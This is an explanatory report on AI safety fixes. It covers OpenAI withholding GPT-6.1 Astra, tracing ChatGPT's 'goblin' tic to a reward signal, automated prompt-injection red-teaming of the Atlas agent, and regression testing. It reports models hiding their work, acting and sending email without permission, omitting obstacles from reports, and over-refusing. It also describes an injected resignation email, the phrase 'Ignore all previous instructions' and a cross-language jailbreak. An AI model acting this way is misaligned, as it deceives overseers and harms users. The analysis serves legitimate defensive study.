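In September 2026, OpenAI had to decide whether to keep its promise to block launches over behaviour. It had released GPT-6 Astra early that month and planned to follow it in October with GPT-6.1 Astra, which it expected to be much better at working without human help. On 28 September it confirmed that it would not release the new model because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'*).

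Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that the model was more deceptive than GPT-6 Astra and did worse on tests of alignment, which measure how well a model does what people want. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the model tried to hide what it had and hadn't done during a task.

OpenAI calls the other problem "scope authorization". According to a Wall Street Journal passage quoted in *GPT-6.1 delayed, DevDay expectations* (Reece, 2026), the model would continue a task without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services when this might be unsafe. For instance, if a user asked such a model to draft an email to a client, it might also send it.

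In April 2025, OpenAI used its tests of deception mainly to track progress, not to stop launches. Seventeen months later, deception by GPT-6.1 Astra was one reason OpenAI stopped its launch, even though the new model was more capable and the company's developer conference was the next day. This is good evidence that OpenAI changed how it makes these decisions. But the later decision was easier, because Astra had failed existing tests, whereas the sycophantic GPT-4o had passed nearly every test and only felt wrong to a few people.

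Not releasing an update avoids most of the problems with rolling it back. Users never had the new version, so they don't lose it and haven't had bad conversations with it. But they have to wait for the improvements, and the developer's own staff aren't protected if they keep using the model. Jain said that OpenAI wanted development to be safe inside the company as well as for users.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after withholding 6.1. In its own summary, which Mowshowitz (2026) goes through point by point in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the company rates the new model as similar to GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. That suggests OpenAI avoided much of the regression in 6.1. However, the new model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to leave out obstacles it knew about when reporting on its work, a milder form of the fault Jain had described. Mowshowitz, who writes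 a widely read newsletter on AI, already considered GPT-6 Astra badly aligned, and argued that as models become more capable, similar scores mean developers are falling behind.

There was also a quick repair in the weeks before the release. OpenAI gave early access to SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) describes a version with the separate guard classifiers switched off, which let the testers see what the model itself would refuse. This version rarely refused requests for help evading biological screening, although earlier models had refused them.

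SecureBio reported this on 30 October, four days after getting access. On 6 November it received updated versions, and the corrected model refused every request in the same test. The versions with all safeguards on had refused throughout, so ordinary users would probably have been protected anyway, as long as the classifiers worked. Because OpenAI already knew about the test, the perfect score doesn't show how well the repair worked on other requests. But the repair took only a week, and OpenAI made it before releasing the model to the public.

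## ChatGPT's goblin habit: a fault traced to its cause

OpenAI's explanation of the sycophantic update was an early assessment, and the company published no experiment to support it. A year later it gave a much fuller diagnosis of a less serious fault, in which its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in answers about unrelated subjects. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes how staff traced the habit to the training process. The habit amused some users and annoyed others, but it was harmless, so the company could explain it in detail without helping anyone misuse the model.

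### From a few complaints to one personality

In November 2025, after the release of GPT-5.1, users complained that ChatGPT was oddly familiar with them, and staff began looking for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen a few uses of "goblin" and "gremlin" asked them to count those words too. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175% since the release, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody found this especially alarming at the time.

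The increase was much larger with GPT-5.4, early the next year. In a Hacker News post titled *Why is GPT-5.4 obsessed with Goblins?*, the user pants2 reported seeing "goblin" in almost every conversation, including one where it appeared three times in four messages. ChatGPT had warned this user about "legal goblins".

OpenAI's staff traced most of the mentions of "goblin" to "Nerdy", one of the personalities users could choose for ChatGPT. Its system prompt instructed the model to use playful language and show enthusiasm for a strange world. Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions. If the model had simply picked up a fashion from the internet, the mentions should have been spread fairly evenly across ChatGPT.

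Suppose a sample of 100,000 responses contained 300 mentions. Nerdy would have produced 2,500 of the responses and 200 of the mentions, or 8 mentions per hundred responses. The other 97,500 responses would contain 100 mentions, about 0.1 per hundred. The ratio doesn't depend on the size of the sample:

(66.7 / 2.5) ÷ (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

On average, responses from ChatGPT's Nerdy personality mentioned goblins about 78 times as often as other responses did. Within that personality, mentions rose by 3,881% between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, to about 40 times the earlier level, according to PC Gamer's *Where the goblins came from*.

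This narrowed the search but didn't establish the cause. The Nerdy prompt might produce whimsical metaphors without any special training, and people who want a nerdy chatbot may talk more about fantasy games. Neither possibility explains very well why goblin mentions became more common from one model to the next, or why a third of them occurred in chats with people who hadn't chosen Nerdy.

### Finding the reward signal

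Staff suspected that reinforcement learning was amplifying the habit. A model in training might explain many times why a program runs slowly, with some answers blaming "a little goblin in the cache" and others just blaming the cache. Because all the answers address the same question, the subject can't explain a consistent difference in scores between the two kinds of answer.

OpenAI used Codex, its AI coding tool, to compare answers that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that didn't. The reward signal that OpenAI had designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets, it gave higher scores to the answers with those words. A signal unaffected by those words would do this about half the time.

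The percentage counts datasets, so it doesn't measure the size of the advantage. The comparison also can't separate the word from the style around it. Answers that mention goblins are probably more playful throughout, and the signal may have favoured the playfulness. Staff could have tested this by replacing "goblin" with "problem" in an answer and scoring both versions, but OpenAI doesn't mention doing so. Training would have made the word more common in either case. The difference matters more for designing the next reward signal, because a signal that favours any playful flourish could produce a new tic even after the goblins are removed.

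### How the habit spread

OpenAI applied this reward only when the model was using the Nerdy prompt. But the model uses the same weights for every conversation, so training it on Nerdy conversations can change its other answers too. Experiments on narrow training have found that more serious faults can spread in a similar way.

To check, staff measured how often the creatures appeared during training, with and without the Nerdy prompt. The two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. To use invented numbers, if mentions rose from 2 to 8 per hundred responses with the prompt and from 0.025 to 0.1 without it, both rates would have quadrupled, but most users would still seldom see a goblin.

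OpenAI concludes that the evidence "suggests" the habit spread from the Nerdy training. The cautious wording is right, because some other part of the same training could have raised both rates. OpenAI could test this directly by training a second copy of the model without the Nerdy reward and counting how often it mentions goblins. That would be expensive for a harmless quirk, and OpenAI reports no such test.

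The company also found a way for the habit to reinforce itself:

1. Training rewards a playful style.
2. Some of the rewarded answers contain creature words.
3. The model uses those words more often in the answers it writes during training.
4. Developers use answers written by the model as examples for fine-tuning.
5. Fine-tuning on them makes the model use the words even more.

This could happen quickly. In an invented example, a model writes 100 answers, two of which mention goblins, and the developer keeps the ten with the highest scores as fine-tuning examples. If the reward signal puts both goblin answers in the top ten, then although nobody intended to teach the model anything about goblins, they appear in 20% of the fine-tuning examples, up from 2% of the original answers.

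A fault can pass from one model to the next through training data. When staff searched the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5, they found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin". The Nerdy personality had been removed from the product, and GPT-5.5 never launched with it, but the personality's effects remained in the training data. Mentions of the creatures rose again from GPT-5.4's level.

### Four fixes in four places

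OpenAI changed the product, the reward signal, the data and the instructions.

| Place | What OpenAI did | What it could fix | Published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT's settings | Retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026 | GPT-5.4, which people were already using | Mentions fell in the version with extended reasoning |
| Reward signal | Removed the signal that favoured creatures | Later training | None for a finished model |
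| Training data | Filtered out examples with creature words | Later training | None for a finished model |
| System prompt | Told GPT-5.5 in Codex not to bring up creatures | GPT-5.5, but only in Codex | No count with and without the instruction |

Retiring the Nerdy personality was the quickest way to reduce mentions of goblins, since two-thirds of them came from it. But people who liked the style lost all of it, much as a rollback removes the good parts of an update along with the bad.

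Filtering the data takes judgement, because some examples that name a creature should be kept. Staff identified mentions of raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons as further tics, but most of the mentions of frogs they found were legitimate. Removing every example that mentioned a frog would have discarded good answers about biology along with a few bad metaphors.

The changes to the reward and the data came too late for GPT-5.5, which had started training before staff found the cause. OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing the model in Codex. The company released it in April with a stopgap instruction in the system prompt. Willison (2026) published the wording, which barred the model from mentioning goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or any other creature unless "absolutely and unambiguously relevant" to the request. The instruction appeared twice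 in a prompt of more than 3,500 words and wasn't in the prompts for earlier models, according to an Ars Technica article quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Codex System Prompt Includes Explicit Directive*.

An instruction like this works only where someone adds it. Arena, a site where people compare models, had no such instruction, and posted a chart showing that creature words had become more common over successive GPT models. Barron Roth, a Google employee, used GPT-5.5 to run AI agents in another program, and his chat logs showed one of them using "goblin" several times in a day. Gizmodo's *Never Talk About Goblins* describes it as a stand-in for a word like "thingy". OpenAI also published a command for users who wanted the creature words back. It copies the Codex instructions, deletes every line that contains "goblins" and starts Codex with the rest.

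The instruction may also have had side effects. *Goblin Mode, 24 Hours Later*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a test in which several models were asked whether goblins were good or bad. GPT-5.5 answered "bad" all ten times without a system prompt and "good" all ten times with the Codex prompt. The prompt contains thousands of other words, so the line about creatures may not be responsible. The change is probably harmless, but a developer who only counted how often the unwanted word appeared would miss it.

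### Why an outsider couldn't find the cause

The same post shows how hard this fault was to reproduce. It describes about an hour of testing in which five GPT models answered short questions, mostly ten times each. When asked through the API for a creature beginning with G, GPT-5.5 chose "giraffe" every time. In five tries in the ChatGPT app, it answered "gorilla" three times, "giraffe" once and "gecko" once. It never mentioned goblins when asked what it would like to discuss about fantasy and adventure. The post treats this as evidence against a fault in training, and leans towards the idea that playing the part of a coding assistant sometimes led the model to mention goblins. OpenAI published its account soon afterwards.

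These tests were reasonable, but a direct question about creatures wouldn't necessarily trigger the model's habit of using goblins as metaphors in answers about other subjects. With only ten answers to each question, the tests would also usually miss a goblin that appeared in one answer in a hundred.

OpenAI could search millions of ordinary conversations, sort them by personality, look up the reward scores and read the training data, while outsiders could see only the model's answers.

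Being able to search for a particular word also helped staff. Faults such as leaving out warnings or agreeing too readily have no single word to count. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a broader method that OpenAI had tried, in which reasoning models look for failures in real conversations by examining how users respond. This could find faults that nobody has thought to search for, but it would probably work less well for faults that users enjoy, such as flattery and, for some people, mentions of goblins.

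Other faults that come from reward signals may be much harder to find. Researchers at Anthropic deliberately trained a model to exploit the biases of reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The trained model withstood red-teaming by testers who could see only its output. Because the researchers built it to be hard to audit, it doesn't show how common such faults are, but it is a reason not to expect every investigation to go as well as this one.

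### A known cause and an unrepaired model

The nearest comparison in software is a bug in a compiler, the program that turns source code into something a computer can run. A faulty compiler can put the same error into every program it builds. Correcting the compiler doesn't fix the programs people have already installed, so someone has to rebuild each one. That takes minutes or hours for most programs, but a language model needs another round of training, and the developer also has to clean the training examples that the faulty process has already produced.

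OpenAI found which signal favoured mentions of creatures, which was enough to identify what to change. It didn't explain why a signal meant to encourage nerdiness favoured goblins over other jokes, and it says the habit may have started before GPT-5.1.

OpenAI retired the personality in March, about four months after the first count in November. That is slow next to Python's three days, but the comparison is a little unfair because OpenAI had no strong reason to hurry at first. The delay mattered because GPT-5.5 began training in the meantime. If staff had followed up the first count, they might have found the cause before the examples reached that model.

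Releasing GPT-5.5 with an instruction about goblins was sensible because the worst result, if the instruction failed, was a strange metaphor. The same approach would be hard to defend if a model had learned to leave out warnings about mixing bleach and acid, since anyone using it without the instruction would be in danger. OpenAI made the opposite choice in September when it withheld GPT-6.1 Astra, even though that model was less lazy than its predecessor, according to *OpenAI Cancels Release of GPT-6.1 Astra Because It 'Regressed' on Safety* (Pearl, 2026).

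OpenAI explained the goblin habit only after it had found the cause, and after users had found the instruction and begun joking about it. According to *'Be Transparent Only If Asked'* (Pearl, 2026), OpenAI announced a different procedure for more serious misbehaviour in September 2026, under which it aims to publish reports whether or not it has "fully explained or mitigated" the behaviour. If a similar rule had covered verbal tics, outsiders could have started looking for the cause in November.

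### What happened in later models

OpenAI released its next family of models, GPT-5.6, on 9 July (Axios, *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool*, 2026), more than three months after it retired the Nerdy personality. Counting creature words in GPT-5.6's output, with no instruction against them, would be a good test of whether the changes to the reward and the data had worked. OpenAI does not appear to have published such a count for this or any later model.

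Users can make a partial check themselves. Codex received new built-in instructions for GPT-5.6, and *Outcome-First Prompting* (Vaughan, 2026) gives a command that prints them. If the line about creatures is gone, OpenAI probably thinks the model no longer needs it. If the line is still there, that may only mean nobody has bothered to remove it.

OpenAI replaced GPT-5.5 for most ChatGPT users without repairing it. New versions of GPT-5.6 took the place of GPT-5.5 Instant in ChatGPT on 6 August, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026). That was 99 days after the company explained what caused the goblin habit.

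Two weeks later there were complaints about a different habit, swearing. TechRadar's *ChatGPT has suddenly started dropping a lot more f-bombs lately* reported that ChatGPT had sworn during a chat about a television series, and that the writer's colleagues and Reddit users had noticed the same thing. This is weak evidence of a new fault. The writer had already said "God damn" in that conversation, so the model may have been matching the tone, and a few anecdotes can't show that swearing had become more common. OpenAI could check by counting the swear words in each version's answers, as it did with "goblin" in November.

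## The Atlas browser agent: a standing cycle of attack and retraining

OpenAI first learned of the goblins from users' complaints, and the delay did no real harm. But if an AI agent can send email and spend money, a complaint could come too late. In October 2025 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Atlas, a web browser with an agent that reads pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. Anyone who can get such an agent to read a web page, email or calendar invitation can try prompt injection. OpenAI therefore set up a standing cycle in which one model searches for attacks that work and the company retrains the agent to resist them.

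OpenAI planned to shut Atlas down on 9 August 2026, less than a year after its release, and moved its browsing features into the ChatGPT desktop app, according to Stan's *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser* (2026). An agent in the app still reads text written by strangers, so it needs the same kind of defence.

### Training a model to attack the agent

For this search, OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train a highly capable language model to write prompt injections (*Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, 2025). Each injection has a harmful goal, such as getting the agent to send an email or make a bank transfer.

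1. The attacking model drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator.
2. The simulator works out what the agent would do if it met that text during a task, and returns a full record of the agent's reasoning and actions.
3. The attacking model uses the record to revise the draft, and repeats the test several times.
4. It settles on a final attack, and training makes successful strategies more likely in future.

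The record is useful because these attacks can take many steps. If an attack needs 30 steps and the agent stops at the 29th, a simple "failed" looks the same as a failure at the first step, whereas the record shows how far the attack got. Outside attackers don't have this record because OpenAI doesn't show users the agent's full reasoning. The company hopes that this advantage and its computing power will let it find attacks before others do.

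In OpenAI's example, the attacking model planted an email in a user's inbox. The user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply. The agent came across the email, followed its instructions and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead of writing the reply.

According to OpenAI, most earlier automated methods found only simple failures, such as getting an agent to produce a particular phrase. OpenAI's method could lead the agent through tens or even hundreds of steps, and it found strategies that had not appeared in the company's human red-teaming or in outside reports. A month earlier, Anthropic had written that human researchers consistently beat automated systems at finding creative attacks on its own browser agent. Both accounts may be right, since a model can find attacks that people miss without finding most of those people would think of.

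### From a successful attack to a new checkpoint

When the attacking model finds a new class of attack that works, OpenAI trains the agent to ignore the planted instructions and continue with the user's task. OpenAI prioritizes the attacks that the agent currently fails to resist. This resembles training on variants of a reported fault, but the developer doesn't have to wait for a report.

OpenAI gives no formula, but researchers usually write this kind of training as a contest between the agent's weights, w, and an attack, a:

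min over w of [ max over a of S(w, a) ]

S is the chance that the attack succeeds. The developer wants weights for which even the best possible attack rarely works. But nobody can try every possible attack, so training reduces S only for the attacks that the search found and any others to which the training generalizes. OpenAI and its critics disagree mainly about how far it generalizes.

By 22 December 2025, OpenAI had sent all Atlas users an update with a retrained checkpoint and stronger safeguards around the model. OpenAI says the attacks it finds also show it how to improve monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's context and other parts of the system, but it doesn't say which attacks led to which changes.

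Atlas also asked users to confirm some actions, such as buying something or sending an email. These requests were already part of the design, and OpenAI doesn't present them as a result of the automated attacks. OpenAI advised users to read the requests carefully, to keep the agent logged out of sites it didn't need, and to avoid broad instructions such as telling the agent to do whatever their emails required.

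OpenAI didn't publish attack success rates from before or after the update, how long a cycle takes, or whether the new checkpoint was worse at ordinary tasks. The last omission matters because some instructions in emails are legitimate. If a user says "fill in the form my accountant sent and follow her notes", an agent that has learned to ignore every instruction in an email will fail.

### Failure rates for other agents

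Anthropic has published figures for Claude in Chrome, a browser agent that it defends in a similar way. Anthropic keeps a library of attacks found by automated attackers, by human red-teamers and by monitoring real use. When a new attack succeeds, it adds the attack to the library and uses it to train later models and the filters around them. One filter scans web content before the model acts on it. A newer one compares each action the agent is about to take with the user's request.

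The August 2025 figures come from an Anthropic passage that Willison (2025) quoted, and the mid-2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome is generally available*.

| Date and model | Attacks | Success without extra safeguards | Success with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2025, pilot version | Anthropic's first test | 23.6% | 11.2% |
| November 2025, Opus 4.5 | Automated attacker, 100 attempts in each setting | 8.0% | 1.4% |
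| Mid-2026, Opus 4.5 | Stronger attacks from professional red-teamers | 17.6% | 16.7%, with the November 2025 safeguards |
| Mid-2026, Opus 5 | The same stronger attacks | 3.8% | 0%, with the 2026 safeguards |

In November 2025, the improved safeguards stopped more than four-fifths of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded against Opus 4.5. The best safeguards from that month stopped only about one in 20 of the newer, stronger attacks. Anthropic changed some of its testing methods between the two tests, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is very large.

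The improvement from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5 is real progress on a hard test. It is less clear whether the zero success rate would hold against another new set of attacks, especially as Anthropic doesn't say whether it kept the test attacks out of its training library. The test was also fairly small. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* lists 129 browser scenarios, and no successful attacks in that many is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 2.3%.

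Success rates also depend on how many times an attacker can try. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports a test by the security firm Gray Swan in which strong attacks on Opus 4.5 succeeded 4.7% of the time on the first attempt, 33.6% within ten attempts and 63% within 100. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the rate within 100 attempts would be about 99%, so the model seems to resist some attacks however often they are repeated. Rates for Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 went as high as 92%.

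Attack success also depends on the agent's task. For Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, VentureBeat reports that no attack succeeded in 200 attempts while the model was writing code in a restricted setting. When the model operated a computer through the screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the success rate within 200 attempts was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. Customers therefore learn very little from a single published success rate unless the developer also states the setting and the number of attempts.

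A new model can also be less resistant to attack than an earlier one. Simula's *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5* concluded that Mythos 5 and its safeguards had become less effective against prompt injection. Anthropic described the model's resistance to attacks on agents as broadly comparable to that of two earlier models, and pointed to its record result on a Gray Swan test. Different tests can support both descriptions, which is a reason to keep running the old tests after each update.

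In June 2026 the security firm LayerX announced that it had tricked several AI browsers, including Atlas, into leaking login details, according to Mascellino's *Researchers Trick AI Browsers Into Leaking Credentials* (2026). LayerX had reported the attack to the companies between October 2025 and January 2026. A Chinese news report, 文少's *ChatGPT、Anthropic等六款AI浏览器被曝安全漏洞，用户面临隐私泄露风险* (2026), says that OpenAI fixed Atlas, Perplexity closed the report on its Comet browser without acting, and Anthropic tried to fix Claude in Chrome, but LayerX found that the attack still worked there. It isn't known whether OpenAI's automated attacker had already found this weakness in Atlas.

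### The argument over endless patching

Nearly a year before OpenAI described its cycle, Williams-King, Oberman and colleagues (2025) argued in *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* that developers were repeating an old mistake from computer security by patching each attack as it appeared, which left models open to similar attacks. They said defenders would keep losing because new attacks took much less effort to invent than new defences.

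One of their examples is the phrase "Ignore all previous instructions", which users could type to make OpenAI's models disregard a system prompt. It worked for 22 months, until July 2024. In another, GPT-4o refused to answer a question about breaking into a car in English or in Japanese, but answered when the user asked in Japanese and requested a reply in English. Williams-King and colleagues suspect that the safety training had covered each language but not the combination. The first XFS patch failed in much the same way, because it blocked one bad value but let another through.

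Their main comparison is with memory corruption, in which a bug lets an attacker's input overwrite a program's memory and sometimes take control of the program. These bugs and related ones make up about 70% of the vulnerabilities reported each year, despite decades of defences for languages such as C. The lasting remedies are to prove the code correct, which takes enormous effort, or to use a language such as Rust that prevents most such errors. They want AI developers likewise to design safety in from the start.

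Describing that design is harder. Their suggestions include having an AI system prove that a planned action is harmless, with simple software to check the proof. But such a proof would require a precise definition of harm, and they acknowledge that human intentions are difficult to formalise.

*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written in December 2025 by David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), explains why the usual software remedy doesn't carry over to language models. It compares prompt injection to attacks on databases. A careless website might put a visitor's text directly into a database command, allowing the visitor to add commands of their own. Programmers can prevent this by sending the command and the text separately, so that the database never runs the text as a command. A language model has no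 such separation, because the developer's instructions, the user's request and a stranger's email all reach it as one series of tokens.

Training can make a model more likely to ignore the email, but it doesn't guarantee that it will. David C therefore thinks that developers may never fully prevent prompt injection and should plan for some attacks to succeed. If a system can't tolerate that risk, a language model may be unsuitable for it. Brave, which makes a competing browser, has also warned that all AI browsers are vulnerable, according to Fortune (2025).

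OpenAI agrees with much of this. It says that prompt injection, like online scams, is unlikely ever to be "fully 'solved'". It defends the cycle by arguing that finding and fixing attacks faster makes attacking more difficult and expensive, even if some attacks always remain.

That is a reasonable aim, but a low average success rate is weaker evidence of achieving it than it seems. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes an email attack from 2025 that worked on ChatGPT half the time in testing. Suppose a developer tests 1,000 attacks, and six work half the time while the rest never work. The average success rate is 0.3%, but a criminal would use only those six, after finding them by practising on an ordinary account. The criminal could then send the same email to a million people. Someone using a jailbreak to get help with a weapon has to question the model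 personally, whereas one effective prompt injection can affect many victims.

Sending an attack to a million people also makes it easier to notice, and OpenAI says it can feed attacks seen in real use into the same cycle. Faster repairs would then give the criminal less time to profit. OpenAI could show that attacks are getting harder to find by reporting how long skilled outsiders need to find a working one before and after each update, but it gave no such figure for Atlas.

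The evidence supports the critics' view that repairs give limited protection against new attacks, since Anthropic's November 2025 safeguards were very weak against newer ones. But it isn't a reason to give up on retraining. Even without the extra safeguards, Opus 5 resisted those attacks far better than Opus 4.5 did, and users of browser agents need some protection while researchers look for a better design.

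### Limiting what the agent can do

A developer can also reduce the damage from a successful attack. David C recommends that when a model processes text from somebody, its privileges drop to that person's. The rule came out of an online discussion between Willison and another programmer, Baibhav Bista.

In the out-of-office example, the agent would start with permission to read and send the user's email. Once it opened a message from a stranger, ordinary software outside the model would remove the agent's permission to send, because a stranger has no right to send email from that account. The planted instructions might still fool the model into writing a resignation letter, but the letter would stay in the drafts folder. This protection doesn't depend on the model recognising the attack, so rewording the instructions wouldn't defeat it.

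This rule makes agents less useful, because much of their usefulness comes from combining the abilities it separates. A user might want an agent to read 50 emails, answer the simple ones and move three meetings. Under the rule, the agent could prepare the replies, but the user would have to approve and send them. An agent that compares prices on unfamiliar websites could no longer place the order. The Record notes that the author of one such proposal accepted that it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents".

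OpenAI uses a less restrictive version. By March 2026, ChatGPT checked whether the model was about to send information from a conversation to a third party. If so, the system either showed the user the information and asked for confirmation, or blocked the action and told the agent to find another way. The check also applied when Atlas opened pages. OpenAI said that the most effective attacks now resemble the tricks fraudsters use on people, and that filters usually miss them. A company limits the refunds a customer service worker can give because it expects customers to deceive some workers, and OpenAI thinks agents need similar limits.

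A stricter option, Lockdown Mode, became available to organisations in February 2026 and to personal accounts in June. OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) describes it as a setting for people with greater security needs, and OpenAI says most users don't need it. In this mode, ChatGPT can browse only stored copies of web pages, so an attacker can't use a live page request to send data out. The mode also turns off or limits file downloads, connections to other services, the research tool and the agent itself. It protects well against attacks on a browser agent, largely by disabling the agent.

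Anthropic has given its browser agent more independence. In August 2025, Claude in Chrome required user approval by default for high-risk actions such as publishing or purchasing. By mid-2026, it could approve actions itself if a classifier rated them safe, although users could turn this off. This makes the agent much more useful and saves people from approving dozens of harmless clicks, but it relies on a classifier's output instead of a person's decision, so it is safe only if the classifier keeps up with new attacks.

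Fixed limits can also have bugs. In November 2026, TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reported that researchers had got past Lockdown Mode and gained access to a user's entire chat history. OpenAI had to patch the flaw.

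## Why it is hard to show that a fix broke nothing else

OpenAI published no figures on whether the retrained Atlas agent had become worse at ordinary tasks. Such figures would have been useful, but even thorough tests could not have shown that nothing had got worse. Christian Kästner, a software engineering researcher at Carnegie Mellon University, gave the underlying reason in a remark that Raffel quoted in Communications of the ACM. Kästner thought people can sensibly ask whether a machine learning model is "acceptable", but not whether it is "correct".

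A program is correct if it does what its specification requires. The test for the dataclass patch, for example, accepts only the number 10. Nobody can write a test like that for a request to summarise a lease or comfort a friend, because there are thousands of good answers and no complete description of what makes them good.

Developers therefore use a grader, often another language model, to score the answers, but scores differ between graders. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) had two models score the same 100 answers from 0 to 10 for how well they fitted human values. Agreement was moderate, at 0.63 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Yet one of the models, Claude Haiku 4.5, gave the same score 94% of the time when it repeated the work, so a grader's scores can be very consistent and still differ from another grader's.

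A developer who reports that a patch broke nothing can only mean that, on the prompts tested, the share of answers the grader marked down did not rise by more than an agreed amount.

### What a clean test result rules out

Suppose a patched model fails with probability p, and the developer runs n independent tests. The chance that all of them come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual convention is to treat a failure rate as ruled out if it would produce a clean result less than 5% of the time. The highest rate still allowed is therefore the one where

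(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3 / n

After 3,000 tests with no failures, the true failure rate could still be as high as 0.1%. At that rate, 100 million similar conversations would produce about 100,000 failures. To lower that upper limit to 100 failures, the developer would need three million tests with no failures.

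The tests also have to be independent. A developer who runs 300 prompts ten times each gets 3,000 answers, but if the model always fails on certain prompts and never on the rest, the repeats add no information. The limit is then 3/300, so the model could fail on up to 1% of prompts.

The bound applies only to the kind of prompt in the sample. Suppose the developer draws 3,000 prompts at random from ordinary use, and 1% of them, about 30, concern household chemicals. If the patch has caused a 5% failure rate on that subject, the developer has about a one in five chance of seeing no failures among those 30 prompts. If the sample leaves out a language, the result sets no bound on failures in that language.

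If the model sometimes failed before the patch, the developer has to detect an increase in the failure rate, which takes even more tests. To have a four-in-five chance of noticing a rise from 1% to 1.2%, the developer would need about 43,000 tests of each version. Checking many abilities also produces false alarms. If the developer checks 100 abilities and flags any drop so large that chance would produce it only one time in 20, a harmless patch will set off about five alarms. Staff who get used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real regression.

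### Regressions hidden by a better total

A patch can reduce the number of failures and still cause many new ones. For example, if a developer runs the same 10,000 tests on both versions and failures fall from 500 to 300, many of those 300 could be on tests that the old version passed.

| | Passes after the patch | Fails after the patch |
|---|---|---|
| Passed before | 9,300 | 200 |
| Failed before | 400 | 100 |

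If a patch fixes 400 failures and creates 200 new ones, the total falls by 200, just as it would if the patch had fixed 200 and created none. The developer therefore can't tell from the totals whether the patch has broken the product of a customer who relied on some of the 200 cases that used to work.

*MUSCLE*, a 2024 paper by Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues at Apple, compared older and newer versions of open models. The researchers trained a LoRA adapter for each version on the same tasks, then counted "negative flips", the test items that the older version got right and the newer one got wrong. On HellaSwag, a multiple-choice test of how a short passage should continue, accuracy barely changed between Llama 1 and Llama 2, from 72.74% to 72.91%. But 10.27% of the items went from right to wrong and slightly more went from wrong to right, so the result changed on about a fifth of the test.

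On school maths problems, accuracy rose from 24.45% with Llama 1 to 33.09% with Llama 2, but Llama 2 failed more than a third of the problems Llama 1 had solved. Such losses, called negative flips, were generally rarer where the newer model was much better. Patches aim to leave overall performance unchanged, so they may be more prone to negative flips.

These models date from 2023, and the change from Llama 1 to Llama 2 is far bigger than a patch. Some items would probably flip even if the same model were trained twice. The figures therefore don't show how many regressions a small repair causes, but they show that a stable average reveals little about changes on individual items.

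Echterhoff and colleagues also reduced the flips by training a new adapter for the newer model, using both versions as teachers. When the adapter predicted the right token, training kept it close to the newer version; otherwise, training pulled it towards the older one. On HellaSwag, this cut negative flips from 10.27% to 6.10% and raised accuracy to 79.53%. But in the update from Phi 1.5 to Phi 2, where the newer model was already much better, flips on the same test rose slightly, from 3.09% to 3.33%.

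A newer benchmark, from *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), applies the same before-and-after comparison to harmful behaviour. The paper points out that existing safety tests measure a model at one moment, so they can't separate the effect of fine-tuning from faults the model already had. The benchmark measures the change in eight kinds of bad behaviour and compares each harmful training set with a similar harmless one. It also reports the model's ability, coherence and refusals.

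### Over-refusal in small groups

Over-refusal often goes unnoticed because it affects few people, such as the biologists whose questions Anthropic's retrained classifier blocked more often. The measured rate of over-refusal depends heavily on whose questions the developer counts.

Suppose one conversation in 20,000 is a nurse asking about a dangerous dose, and a patch raises the refusal rate for these from 5% to 40%. In 100 million conversations, 1,750 more nurses would get no answer, yet the overall refusal rate would rise by less than two thousandths of a percentage point. A random sample of 10,000 conversations would more likely than not contain no such question. To detect the change, the developer would have to collect these questions on purpose and report their refusal rate separately.

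Even then, someone has to decide which refusals were wrong. A refusal rate on real traffic presumably includes some refusals the developer wanted, and graders may disagree about the rest.

Correcting over-refusal is also a patch, and it can have side effects. Schreiber and Goldstein imagine a defence ministry that fine-tunes a model to refuse less and ends up with one that deceives its users. That outcome is extreme, but it is a good reason to test the model on harmful requests after every attempt to make it more helpful.

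### Insecure code and harmful advice

A patch can also change a model's answers on subjects that the patch's training data doesn't cover. Betley and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each paired with an answer containing a security weakness that the user hadn't asked for. Afterwards, the model's answers to questions unrelated to code sometimes expressed a wish to harm people or take over the world, an effect researchers call emergent misalignment.

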